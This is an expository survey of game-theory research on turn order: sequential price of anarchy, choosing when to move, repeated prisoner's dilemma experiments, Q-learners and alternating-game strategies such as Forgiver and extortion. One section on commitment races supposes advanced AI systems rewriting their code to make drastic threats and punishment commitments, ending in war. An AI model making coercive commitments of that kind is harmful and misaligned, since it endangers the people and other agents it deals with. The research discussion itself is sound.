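When more than two players move in turn, all but the first and last both follow and lead. In *The Curse of Simultaneity*, Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012) asked whether a group does better when its members choose one after another and see all earlier choices. The price of anarchy, a measure of how badly self-interested players can do, is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The sequential price of anarchy replaces the worst equilibrium with the worst outcome of backward induction, and some studies take the worst outcome over all orders of play.

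In one class of games that Paes Leme and colleagues studied, players assign jobs to machines, and each player's cost is the total running time of the machine it picks. Suppose job 1 takes 1 minute on machine A and 100 on machine B, and job 2 takes 100 minutes on A and 1 on B. If both jobs are on their slow machines, each player's cost is 100. This is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would share a machine with the other job and have a cost of 101. If the players choose in turn, each picks the machine that is fast for its job, and each has a cost of 1. When players choose simultaneously, the price of anarchy in such games has no upper limit, even with two players and two machines. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that it has a limit in the sequential version, although that limit grows exponentially with the number of players.

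Their results for cost sharing are stronger. Suppose ten players each need a machine. Each can rent a private one for 1, or any number can share a large one that costs 1.10 in total. If all ten choose at once, renting privately is an equilibrium, because anyone who switched alone would pay the full 1.10. If they choose in turn, the last player will join the large machine as long as someone else has. The ninth therefore joins, knowing that the tenth will follow, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier player. All ten share the machine and pay 0.11 each.

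For *n* players, the simultaneous game can cost up to *n* times the minimum. If all machines have a fixed cost that their users split equally, sequential play costs at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* times the minimum, which is about 2.9 times for ten players. When no player faces an exact tie, the order of play does not affect the outcome.

The players have to anticipate what others will do later. If each looked only at the current cost, the first would choose to pay 1 rather than 1.10, and so would everyone after it. As in the stag hunt, learning agents could acquire this foresight only if earlier players still try the large machine after later players have learned to join.

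These improvements depend on the details of the game. Correa, de Jong and colleagues (2019) report in *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing* that Bilò and colleagues later found much weaker guarantees when players can be exactly indifferent between actions. In cost-sharing games with such ties, the sequential price of anarchy can again grow roughly in proportion to the number of players.

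Correa and colleagues studied drivers who travel between the same two points on a network where each road's travel time rises in proportion to the number of drivers on it. With two drivers, moving in turn lowers the worst possible ratio from 8/5 to 7/5. With many drivers, the ratio can grow without limit in sequential play, while in simultaneous play it never exceeds 5/2.

In their two-driver example, the first driver causes waste by taking a roundabout route that uses parts of both good routes. This leaves the second driver no better option than a direct road that costs 4. The detour costs the first driver 3, so the total is 7, although the two could have travelled for a total of 5. The shorter route would also cost the first driver 3, because the second driver would share one of its roads. A tiny change in the road costs makes the first driver strictly prefer the detour.

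The unlimited losses require a more elaborate plan, in which all drivers follow a set of slow routes. If one driver departs from the plan, later drivers choose routes that punish that driver without adding to their own travel time. Correa and colleagues concede that this construction may be somewhat unrealistic and cite later work suggesting that it depends on ties between routes. Even two drivers may find it hard to work out the result of backward induction, because the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently.

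### Choosing when to move

In the games so far, the players have not chosen the order of play. Hamilton and Slutsky introduced a game in 1990 in which they do, and van Damme and Hurkens (1993) analysed which outcomes survive. Each player chooses one of two periods to act in. If one acts early and the other waits, the player who waits sees the other's action before acting. If both pick the same period, they move simultaneously.

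In the quantity duopoly, both firms waiting is not an equilibrium, because each would earn 16 and could earn 18 by committing early to 6. One firm leading while the other waits is an equilibrium, and so is both firms committing to 4 in the first period. Each firm would like to lead, but neither can gain by producing more if its rival commits to 4 at the same time. If both try to lead by producing 6, total output is 12, the price is zero and both earn nothing.

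In the price game, a firm earns 25 if it follows, 18 if it leads, and 16 if both wait, so each has a reason to let the other move first. Agents that can act whenever they are ready may therefore race to move in one game and wait for each other in another.

Van Damme and Hurkens showed that letting players choose when to move eliminates most mixed equilibria. In Bach or Stravinsky, for example, suppose both friends plan to pick a concert at random. If one picks early, the other gains by waiting to see the choice. But if one waits, the other gains by committing to their own favourite. A mixed equilibrium survives only if neither player could gain by leading, so this one is eliminated.

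Pure equilibria are harder to eliminate, even when everyone would prefer another outcome. In one of van Damme and Hurkens's examples, two players get 2 each by coordinating on one option, 1 each by coordinating on the other and nothing if they fail to match. Whoever moved first would choose the better option, yet both may commit immediately to the worse one because each expects the other to do so. Van Damme and Hurkens rule this out only with solution concepts that treat an equilibrium as the end point of an adjustment process. This gives some reason to expect trial and error to lead to the better option, but they did not test a learning algorithm.

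### A race to commit

If committing first is valuable enough, agents may commit before they have thought it through. Kokotajlo (2019) makes this argument in *The Commitment Races problem*, which is mainly about advanced AI systems that can modify themselves. The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose. Such an agent will threaten another if it expects the other to give in, and it will give in to credible threats itself. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both throw out their steering wheels before noticing what the other has done, they crash.

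In this argument, an agent moves first if it commits before learning about the others' commitments, regardless of who commits earlier in time. An agent gives way to the commitments it already knows about when it makes its own, so it may be better off committing before it learns much about the others. Kokotajlo gives the example of two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who makes unfair demands. Their definitions of fairness differ slightly, so when they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully and they end up at war.

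Kokotajlo argues that even wiser agents might not avoid this problem, because each has an incentive to commit before the others, although all of them would benefit from thinking longer. Costly fights are fairly rare among people, who have reputations to protect, but Kokotajlo replies that reputation may restrain AI systems less and that a program could make a drastic commitment simply by changing its code. The post offers no formal model or experiment, and Kokotajlo describes its claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held".

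Agents can also reduce the reward for committing early by sometimes refusing unfair demands. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide, and the second considers an equal split fair. If the first commits to demanding $6, the second can accept with a probability just below 5/6. The first then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so it would do better to ask for half. This deters an agent that anticipates the policy and responds to incentives. But if the first agent commits to $6 without knowing the policy, about one negotiation in six fails and both get nothing.

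*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post, originally proposed that an agent could resist such pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other agent. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the proposal might keep a small conflict between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

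## Does moving in turn make cooperation in a repeated dilemma more likely?

Moving in turn does not produce cooperation in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation can last in a repeated dilemma, and standard theory predicts that it can do so under the same conditions whether players move simultaneously or in turn. Yet in some experiments people cooperate far more when they move in turn.

### The patience threshold

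Let *t* be the temptation payoff, *c* the payoff from mutual cooperation, *d* the payoff from mutual defection and *s* the sucker payoff. After each round, the game continues with probability δ, so it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Suppose both players use grim trigger, which means they cooperate until someone defects and then defect in every later round.

If they move simultaneously, a player who keeps cooperating expects *c*/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets *t* once and *d* in every later round, which comes to *t* + δ*d*/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

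δ ≥ (*t* − *c*)/(*t* − *d*).

With the payoffs from the first section (50 for temptation, 40 for mutual cooperation and 25 for mutual defection), the threshold is 10/25, so players can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 40%.

If the players move in turn, a second mover that has just seen its partner cooperate faces the same comparison as under simultaneous moves. The first mover no longer gains by defecting, because the second mover sees the defection and answers it in the same round, so defecting brings 25 rather than 50. But the second mover can still gain as much as before by defecting, so the threshold stays at 0.4. Ghidoni and Suetens point out that grim trigger is the harshest possible punishment in both versions, so no other threat could lower the threshold.

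Always defecting is also an equilibrium in both versions, however patient the players are. Above the threshold, the theory therefore allows both cooperation and defection, and gives no reason to expect more of either when players move in turn.

### What a cooperator stands to lose

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) and Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) proposed measures of how risky it is to start cooperating. Both measures simplify the repeated game to one initial choice between always defecting and following a conditional strategy such as grim trigger.

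Suppose a player thinks its partner will cooperate conditionally with probability *p*. Against such a partner, the conditional strategy earns *c* − *t* + δ(*c* − *d*)/(1 − δ) more than always defecting. Against a permanent defector, it earns *d* − *s* less, all of it lost in the first round. The two strategies are equally good when *p* equals

(*d* − *s*)/(*c* + *d* − *t* − *s* + δ(*c* − *d*)/(1 − δ)).

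If *p* is below this value, always defecting is better. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) uses the standard name for this range of beliefs, the basin of attraction of always defecting. Cooperating is risky when the basin is wide.

With *c* = 40 and a sucker payoff of 12, a player who cooperates with a defector loses 13. If δ is 0.5, a player who cooperates with a conditional cooperator gains only 5, so the critical belief is 13/18, or 0.72. If δ is 0.75, the gain is 35 and the critical belief falls to 13/48, or 0.27. Both values of δ are above the patience threshold, but at 0.5 a player has to be nearly three-quarters sure that its partner is a conditional cooperator before cooperating is the better choice.

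Moving in turn removes this risk for the second mover. If the first mover defects, the second mover defects too and gets 25, the same as a permanent defector would get. If the first mover cooperates, the second mover can cooperate knowing that it will not be exploited in that round. Above the patience threshold, conditional cooperation is therefore at least as good as always defecting, whatever the second mover believes, and the basin shrinks to zero. A first mover who understands this expects its cooperation to be returned, so it cooperates too. Ghidoni and Suetens note in *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games* (2019), an earlier version of their study, that the simplified sequential game is not a stag hunt, unlike the simultaneous one described in the first section.

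The argument is weaker for the first mover, who must be confident that the second mover cares only about its own payoffs and will act on them. But even a doubtful first mover risks less by cooperating than a player in the simultaneous game. If it defects, it gets 25 a round from either kind of partner, because a conditional cooperator will defect in the same round, so it can't get 50 by exploiting a trusting partner. With *c* = 40 and δ = 0.5, the first mover should cooperate if it thinks the chance that its partner is a conditional cooperator is above 13/43, or about 30%, compared with 72% when both move simultaneously.

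### An experiment with six versions of the dilemma

Ghidoni and Suetens tested this with 540 participants in Valencia. They used three payoffs for mutual cooperation and two probabilities of another round, with simultaneous and sequential versions of each combination. Each participant played one version of the repeated game 50 times and was randomly re-paired before each game. In the sequential versions, one player in each pair was also randomly assigned to move first throughout the game. The main measure was average first-round cooperation in the last 20 games, when participants had experience.

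| Payoff *c* | Chance of another round | Patience threshold | Critical belief, simultaneous | Critical belief, in turn | Effect of moving in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 1 | 1 | Not significant, both near 0% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0 | Large increase |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0 | Large increase |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0 | Large increase |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0 | Not significant |
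| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0 | Not significant, both near 100% |

*The other payoffs are 50 for temptation, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for the sucker. The effect is on first-round cooperation.*

The three large increases were between 38 and 41 percentage points. They occurred where cooperation was a risky equilibrium, as the theory of strategic risk predicts. The theory predicts their size less well, because the increases were almost equal even though the critical belief was 0.81 in one of these settings and 0.38 in another.

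The differences took time to appear. In the sequential games above the threshold, people cooperated more as they gained experience. In the simultaneous games, cooperation rose clearly only in the two settings with the lowest risk. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, it began well above zero and then collapsed under both move orders.

In the three risky settings, first movers cooperated more often than players who moved simultaneously, and so did second movers whose partner had cooperated. Across all six settings, second movers cooperated 43.9% to 95.4% of the time after their partner cooperated, and rarely after their partner defected.

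Neither end of that range fits players who care only about their own payoffs, because they would never return cooperation below the threshold and would always return it above. When cooperation was not an equilibrium, a few people did most of the cooperating. Of the 54 participants who met a cooperative first mover in this case, 18 cooperated in return more than half the time. In the three settings with the strongest incentives to cooperate, a few people were responsible for most of the defections. If the gap came from mistakes that everyone made at a similar rate, people in the same setting would have behaved alike. Ghidoni and Suetens conclude that some people like to return cooperation and others like to defect.

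First movers seem to have learned how likely their partners were to return cooperation. They almost never cooperated in groups where too few second movers reciprocated to make cooperation profitable, and they cooperated more as it became more profitable. The increase was gradual, without a sudden switch at the break-even point, perhaps because some first movers disliked the thought of ending up with less than their partner.

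### When cooperation is not an equilibrium

Kartal and Müller (2018), in *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation*, model such tastes directly. Each player has a private taste for cooperation and starts by cooperating if that taste is strong enough. A second mover who has just seen cooperation faces no risk, so even a fairly weak taste is enough. A first mover needs a stronger taste, and a player in the simultaneous game needs the strongest. More pairs should therefore achieve mutual cooperation when they move in turn.

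Moving in turn does not necessarily increase total cooperation, because a second mover who would have cooperated without knowing the partner's choice will defect after seeing the partner defect. Kartal and Müller proved that mutual cooperation becomes more common in the first round, but they could not prove the same for individual acts of cooperation.

They tested the model in Vienna, using the setting in the first row of the table, where payoff-maximising players should always defect. The 280 participants played a simultaneous version, a sequential version or a simultaneous version with a chat before each round. In first rounds, 30.9% of first movers cooperated, compared with 17.1% of players who moved simultaneously. Both players cooperated in 19.3% of sequential pairs and 4.4% of simultaneous ones. Ghidoni and Suetens summarise the gain as about 20 percentage points, but in these figures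 it is 14 points for first movers and 15 for mutual cooperation.

This seems to conflict with the Valencia experiment, where turn order had no significant effect in the same setting. Part of the difference is that Ghidoni and Suetens averaged over both roles and looked only at experienced players. Averaged over both roles, the gain in Vienna was only about 9 points, because many second movers faced a first mover who defected. In Valencia too, second movers who saw the first mover cooperate were much more likely to cooperate than people who moved simultaneously.

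Chat raised cooperation far more than turn order did: 79.1% of the players who could chat cooperated in first rounds. Ghidoni and Suetens point out that turn-taking, unlike chat, protects the second mover from the sucker payoff even if the partner is lying.

Experiments on dilemmas that people play only once have given mixed results. The effect of moving in turn seems to depend on the payoffs and on who takes part, according to Ghidoni and Suetens's review. Results are also mixed when one person contributes to a common fund before the others and everyone knows the payoffs. When the first person has private information about the game, going first does raise contributions, perhaps because the others can learn something from that person's choice. But private information can also hinder cooperation. In a repeated game that Wilson and Vespa studied in 2020, one player knew more about the payoffs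 than the other, and cooperation did not predominate even though the players moved in turn.

The same reduction in risk may help explain why people cooperate so much in continuous-time experiments, where they can see and answer each other's moves at any moment.

### When there are no shared rounds

In Ghidoni and Suetens's sequential games, both players make a new choice in every round. An alternating game has no shared rounds. The players take turns, and each choice stays in force until the player who made it moves again. Lagunoff and Matsui (1996) found in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* that such staggered moves can eliminate every bad equilibrium in one class of games.

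Their result applies to pure coordination games, in which the players' payoffs always rise and fall together. Suppose two players get 4 each if both choose A, 3 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. If they repeat this game with simultaneous moves, both choosing B forever is an equilibrium, because a player who switches to A while the other stays with B gets nothing instead of 3.

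If they alternate, one player can switch to A and keep that choice in place while the other sees it and responds. Both get nothing for one period, but the other player then does best by switching to A as well, and from then on they get 4 each. Averaged over the whole future, with each period weighted by δ relative to the one before, switching gives each player 4δ, compared with 3 for staying at B. Switching is better if δ is above 0.75, so sufficiently patient players can't remain stuck at B.

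This argument depends on the pair staying at A once they get there, which is harder to prove. In many repeated games, the threat of punishment for staying can make a player leave a good outcome. But here the punisher would lose exactly as much as the player being punished, so it would punish only if threatened with something worse. Whoever had to carry out that second threat would in turn need a still worse threat. Payoffs have a lowest value, so the threats cannot keep getting worse indefinitely. Lagunoff and Matsui extend the result to any finite number of players and to moves at random times, provided no two players can move at once.

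The prisoner's dilemma lies outside this class, because when one player gets the temptation payoff, the other gets the sucker payoff. For games like it, Yoon (2001) proved a folk theorem in *A Folk Theorem for Asynchronously Repeated Games*. Even when moves are staggered, sufficiently patient players can sustain nearly any outcome that gives each of them more than the others could hold it down to. The theorem requires that no two players have equivalent payoffs, and that the wait until everyone has had a chance to move be bounded, or at least have a finite average of a suitably regular kind.

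Yoon's proof is difficult because players may react slowly. A player who breaks an agreement may get another turn, and could break it again, before the others have switched to punishing. The punishment in the proof therefore grows longer with each further violation. Wen (2002), in *Repeated Games with Asynchronous Moves*, showed that the order of moves can also change the minimum payoff a player can secure, and therefore which outcomes a folk theorem covers. In the dilemma, though, a player can always secure the mutual-defection payoff by defecting, and always defecting remains an equilibrium.

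Even the stag hunt is not a pure coordination game, because if only one player hunts the stag, that player gets 0 while the other gets 3 for a hare. Lagunoff and Matsui also have a result for games in which one outcome is best for everyone. If the second-highest payoff is low enough, the best outcome is the only equilibrium for some intermediate level of patience. A second-highest payoff less than 40% of the way from the worst payoff to the best is low enough. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 0, 3 and 4, it is 75% of the way, which is too high for their argument to work.

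Taking turns therefore does not by itself make cooperation the only stable outcome of a dilemma. The argument that it favors cooperation depends on strategic risk and on whether agents respond to that risk.

### Learners without beliefs

A Q-learner estimates the value of its own actions and doesn't predict whether its partner will cooperate. The patience threshold still applies to a Q-learner if its partner's strategy is fixed. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that an agent facing a fixed strategy with finite memory has an ordinary single-agent problem. A Q-learner that plays the dilemma against grim trigger can therefore learn to cooperate if its discount factor is above 0.4 and it can tell whether anyone has defected. This reduction to a single-agent problem fails when the partner is also learning.

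Something like strategic risk also affects cooperation among learning agents. Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated pairs of Q-learners that remembered one round and moved simultaneously. To predict when they would cooperate, Schaefer used the same simplified choice between always defecting and grim trigger, and compared how strongly an evolving population would tend toward each. This comparison, which depends heavily on the sucker payoff, predicted the learners' behaviour well. Across settings, the learners' cooperation rates correlated above 0.8 with those of people in laboratory experiments.

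*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) suggests how risk can matter even when learners hold no beliefs. Its learners never stop trying random actions, so they keep moving between strategies. An agent abandons a strategy when a run of unlucky rewards reverses the order of two of its value estimates, which is more likely if the estimates are close together. Meylahn and Schäfer compared the gap between estimates under always defecting with the gap under "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy that cooperates only if both players made the same choice in the last round. The comparison accurately predicted which settings would favour cooperation.

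Algorithms may be even more sensitive to risk than people. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, found that their Q-learners cooperated less than human players did, especially when cooperation was risky or was not an equilibrium. If algorithms are more sensitive to risk, turn-taking could help them more. But the gain in Vienna depended on people who enjoy returning cooperation, and a program that maximises its own reward has no such preference unless a designer adds it.

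The argument is weakest on the second mover's incentive to cooperate. In a stag hunt, the second mover gains immediately by matching the first mover's cooperation. In the dilemma, it benefits from doing so only if the first mover will treat it better in later rounds, and a first mover that is still learning may not. If the first mover ignores the past, the second mover learns to defect, and the first mover then learns that cooperating brings 12. For either to learn to cooperate, the other must already be a conditional cooperator.

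Turn-taking could still help learners escape mutual defection. In *Learned Collusion* (2023), simple Q-learners that moved simultaneously escaped it only when both happened to try cooperating in the same round. If each independently tries it in 5% of rounds, that happens about once in 400 rounds. With turn-taking, a second mover that had learned to return cooperation would turn nearly all of the first mover's attempts into mutual cooperation, but one that had not would respond to nearly all of them with defection.

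Turn-taking might reduce cooperation among learners that have no memory of past rounds. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes simultaneous-move Q-learners that cooperate in irregular cycles, although they can't remember a betrayal and so can't retaliate. When the estimated value of cooperating falls below that of defecting, both agents defect. Defecting then brings them so little that its estimated value soon drops too, and they return to cooperation. A second mover that sees the first mover's choice would keep separate estimates for a partner who cooperates and one who defects. It would learn that defecting yields a higher payoff in both cases, which should break the cycle.

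No published study appears to have answered this question by training reinforcement learners on the same repeated dilemma with both simultaneous and sequential moves. The closest experiment is in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Chicken with two and four players. It varied the order in which agents learned, not the order in which they moved, and the agents reached similar solutions whether they learned one after another or all at once.

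A direct test could reuse the six settings from Valencia and change only whether the second mover's input includes the first mover's current choice. Besides removing risk, this change would double the number of situations the second mover has to learn about, from four to eight if it remembers one round. The second mover would get less experience of each, so the experimenter would have to train the agents long enough to tell slow learning from a failure to cooperate.

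## Which reciprocal strategies survive when players alternate?

Grim trigger can sustain cooperation between patient players, but a single mistake ends it permanently. Biologists and game theorists have therefore looked for strategies that punish defection but recover from mistakes. Which of these strategies work best depends on whether players move simultaneously or alternate.

### Strategies as four probabilities

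A memory-one strategy depends only on each player's last move. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, *p*CC, *p*CD, *p*DC and *p*DD. The first letter stands for the player's own last move and the second for the other player's, so *p*CD is the probability of cooperating after being exploited.

| Strategy | *p*CC | *p*CD | *p*DC | *p*DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
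| Generous Tit-for-Tat | 1 | *g* | 1 | *g* |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Firm-but-Fair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*The probability g lies between 0 and 1.*

Tit-for-Tat copies the other player's last move. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* recounts that it won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Generous Tit-for-Tat does the same but forgives some defections. Win-Stay Lose-Shift repeats its last move if the other player cooperated and changes it if the other player defected. Firm-but-Fair always returns cooperation and defects after being exploited, but offers to cooperate again after mutual defection.

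In the simultaneous game, both players base their next choice on the same round, but in the alternating game they respond to different pairs of moves because each player moves between the other's turns.

### One mistaken defection

Suppose A and B both use Win-Stay Lose-Shift and have been cooperating when A defects by mistake. If they move simultaneously, A gains from defecting and defects again in the next round, while B loses from cooperating and switches to defection. Each has now faced a defection, so both switch back to cooperating.

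If the players alternate, B sees A's defection and defects. A then switches to cooperation because B defected. But B has now defected and seen A cooperate, which counts as a win, so B defects again. A responds by defecting, B switches to cooperation, and A defects again. From then on, only one move in three is cooperative until another mistake happens to restore cooperation.

| Strategy of both players | Simultaneous rounds (A's move, then B's) | Alternating moves, in order |
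|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | DC, CD, DC, CD, … | D, D, D, D, D, D, … |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | DC, DD, CC, CC, … | D, D, C, D, D, C, … |
| Firm-but-Fair | DC, CD, DC, CD, … | D, D, C, C, C, C, … |

*The first D in each sequence is A's mistake.*

Firm-but-Fair differs from Win-Stay Lose-Shift only in *p*DC. In alternating play, this difference lets B cooperate once A does, so cooperation resumes after one defection each. In simultaneous play, it does harm because A returns to cooperation in the same round in which B retaliates, and the two keep taking turns exploiting each other. Generous Tit-for-Tat recovers under both move orders, but its recovery time depends on chance.

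### From the first simulations to Forgiver

Win-Stay Lose-Shift became prominent through evolutionary simulations in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). In *The alternating prisoner's dilemma*, Sigmund and Nowak (1994) pointed out that the existing literature was based entirely on the simultaneous game. They found that Win-Stay Lose-Shift often won when players moved simultaneously, but that alternating play favoured Generous Tit-for-Tat. Win-Stay Lose-Shift could succeed in the alternating game only if players remembered more than their last encounter.

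Frean also simulated alternating play in 1994. These early simulations often led to strategies that resembled Firm-but-Fair, except that they cooperated only sometimes after mutual defection.

*Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) compared all 26 strategies that a machine with one or two internal states can carry out, with the machines sometimes making mistakes. Its "Forgiver" strategy is Firm-but-Fair without randomness. Over a whole game, two Forgivers earned 174.8 each, compared with 106.5 for two Win-Stay Lose-Shift players and 104.5 for two Tit-for-Tat players. Two unconditional cooperators earned 190, but permanent defectors could exploit them badly.

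Zagorsky and colleagues then let more successful strategies spread, starting from many random mixtures of the 26 strategies. When cooperation gave the other player three times what the cooperator gave up, 77% of the mixtures ended in a cooperative population that was 82.6% Forgiver. Another 18% ended with everyone using grim trigger, and 5% with everyone always defecting. When cooperation gave the other player only twice what the cooperator gave up, 33% of the mixtures ended in a population that included Forgiver.

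### An equilibrium test with only four deviations

These simulations showed which strategies tended to win under particular settings. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) derives mathematically which memory-one strategies are equilibria.

They used the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give the other player a larger benefit *b*, and a defector does nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gets *b* for defecting against a cooperator, *b* − *c* for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −*c* for cooperating with a defector. It suits alternating play because each move has its own cost and benefit, so it doesn't matter how moves are grouped into rounds. Defecting always saves *c* in the donation game, whereas in the first section's dilemma it gains 10 against a cooperator but 13 against a defector.

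Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that remembering more than a memory-one opponent brings no advantage. Park and colleagues proved that in the alternating game a player loses nothing by remembering even less than such an opponent. Suppose B uses a memory-one strategy and A is about to move. B's next choice will depend on B's last move and the move A is about to make. A's previous move no longer matters, so A needs to know only B's last move. In the simultaneous game, B's current choice does depend on A's previous move, so A may do better by remembering it.

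A therefore only needs to consider whether B last cooperated or defected. This leaves four deterministic strategies: always cooperate, always defect, Tit-for-Tat, and its opposite, which defects after cooperation and cooperates after defection. If none of these four earns more against a memory-one strategy than that strategy earns against itself, the memory-one strategy is a Nash equilibrium, even against deviations with a longer finite memory.

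Suppose *b* is 3 and *c* is 1. Two Firm-but-Fair players who make no mistakes earn 2 each per round. The four deviations do no better against Firm-but-Fair:

- A permanent defector receives 3 every second round, because its partner retaliates once and then tries cooperating again, so it averages 1.5.
- An unconditional cooperator or a Tit-for-Tat player earns 2.
- A player who does the opposite of Tit-for-Tat averages 1.

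In general, a memory-one strategy sustains full cooperation as an equilibrium without errors if it meets three conditions:

*p*CC = 1

*p*CD ≤ 1 − *p*DD × *c*/(*b* − *c*)

*p*CD ≤ 1 − *p*DC × *c*/*b*

The first condition keeps two such players cooperating. The second makes permanent defection unprofitable, and the third does the same for playing the opposite of Tit-for-Tat. Firm-but-Fair meets these conditions because its *p*CD is 0 and its two upper limits are 1/2 and 2/3. Unconditional cooperation fails because its *p*CD is 1. Firm-but-Fair would also fail if *b* were less than 2*c*, because a permanent defector would then gain more from its partner's repeated offers than from mutual cooperation.

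These conditions are the same for the simultaneous game, so the same memory-one strategies can sustain cooperation in both games as long as nobody makes a mistake.

### Why mistakes change the result

Park and colleagues next assumed that players sometimes make the opposite of the move they intend. In the simultaneous game, Win-Stay Lose-Shift is then evolutionarily stable if the benefit is more than twice the cost and errors are rare enough. Once everyone uses it, selection drives out any small group that plays differently. In the alternating game, no cooperative memory-one strategy is evolutionarily stable, and any that is an equilibrium must include some randomness.

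The reason is that a player must give up some payoff to restore cooperation. Suppose B has just defected, B always returns A's cooperation, and errors are very rare. If A defects, B cooperates next with probability *p*DD. If A cooperates, A gives up 1 but B is sure to cooperate next, which raises A's expected payoff from B's move by 3(1 − *p*DD). The two options are equally good when *p*DD is 2/3. A does better to defect and leave B to restore cooperation if B is more forgiving than this, and to cooperate immediately if B is less forgiving.

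Firm-but-Fair has a *p*DD of 1, so a Tit-for-Tat player can exploit it by leaving all such repairs to its partner. An equilibrium strategy needs a *p*DD that makes the two options equally good. With errors in 2% of moves, the required value is about 0.65 for both Generous Tit-for-Tat and a randomised version of Firm-but-Fair. These two strategies are the ends of a continuous range of cooperative equilibria, which exists only if the error rate is below (1 − *c*/*b*)/2, or one third in this example.

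These equilibria are open to invasion because both responses to a defection are equally good. Unconditional cooperators and Tit-for-Tat players therefore do as well as everyone else and can become common by chance. If enough players cooperate unconditionally, defectors can then invade.

### How much cooperation evolves

Park and colleagues simulated populations, usually of 100 members, who tended to copy others with higher payoffs and occasionally tried random new strategies. Without errors, cooperation rates were almost identical in the simultaneous and alternating games. With errors in 2% of moves, cooperation was consistently more common in the simultaneous game. The gap was widest for intermediate benefits and error rates. Cooperation evolved in neither game when benefits were small and errors frequent, and in both when benefits were large and errors rare.

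This is compatible with the experiment in Valencia, where people cooperated more when they moved in turn. Moving in turn helped there by reducing strategic risk, and Park and colleagues' main model has none. Its games never end and only average payoffs count, so a player loses nothing by cooperating once with someone who defects. The remaining obstacle to cooperation is the difficulty of recovering from mistakes. The simultaneous game also produced more cooperation when games lasted 25 rounds on average, although even then an initial loss is small compared with what players can gain later.

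Both results fit a 1996 experiment in which Wedekind and Milinski compared how people play simultaneous and alternating dilemmas. Park and colleagues cite it as evidence that players need to be more forgiving when they alternate.

The simulations also covered games without a regular turn order, in which the same player could move several times in a row. Players still sustained cooperation with strategies like Generous Tit-for-Tat and the randomised Firm-but-Fair, but cooperation was most likely when they strictly alternated turns.

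The difference in stability remained when Park and colleagues examined deterministic strategies with a longer memory, which use each player's last two moves. In the simultaneous game, many were evolutionarily stable, including several very cooperative ones. In the alternating game, the only strategy stable over a wide range of settings was to always defect. Yet cooperation evolved to much the same level in both games. In a finite population, chance eventually displaces even a stable strategy, so the amount of cooperation also depends on how quickly cooperative strategies return. The lack of a stable cooperative strategy is therefore weak evidence that a population will cooperate less.

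### Forcing an unequal split

Press and Dyson discovered that some memory-one strategies let one player in a repeated dilemma enforce a fixed linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other does. They called these zero-determinant strategies, after the determinant in their proof. An extortionate strategy secures its player a larger share of the gains above mutual defection.

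In one example, the payoffs are 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Player A wants its surplus, meaning its payoff above 1, to be three times player B's.

| Last round (A's move, then B's) | A's surplus | B's surplus | A's surplus minus three times B's | Probability that A cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 |
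| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strategy works because of a fact about averages that Ethan Akin used in a later proof. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the total change in A's move over a game can never exceed 1, so the average change from one move to the next must be close to zero in a long game. A has chosen its probabilities so that the expected change after each outcome is 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. That number must also average zero, so A's average surplus is three times B's.

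B does best by always cooperating, which earns it about 1.91 and A about 3.73. A player that adapts only to raise its own payoff can therefore end up rewarding the extortioner. If B understands what A is doing, it can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both payoffs, in the hope that A will ask for less. Other zero-determinant strategies, known as equalizers, let A fix B's average payoff at any level between 1 and 3. A cannot fix its own payoff this way.

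McAvoy and Hauert (2016), in *Autocratic strategies for alternating games*, proved that autocratic strategies also exist when players alternate, whether the enforcing player moves first or second. If future payoffs count as much as present ones, the same extortionate strategy for the donation game works under both simultaneous and alternating moves.

If players discount the future, the right strategy depends on who starts, because the player who moves second cannot influence the opening move. The minimum discount factor is the same in all these cases. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a player needs a discount factor of at least 0.6 to claim three times the other player's payoff.

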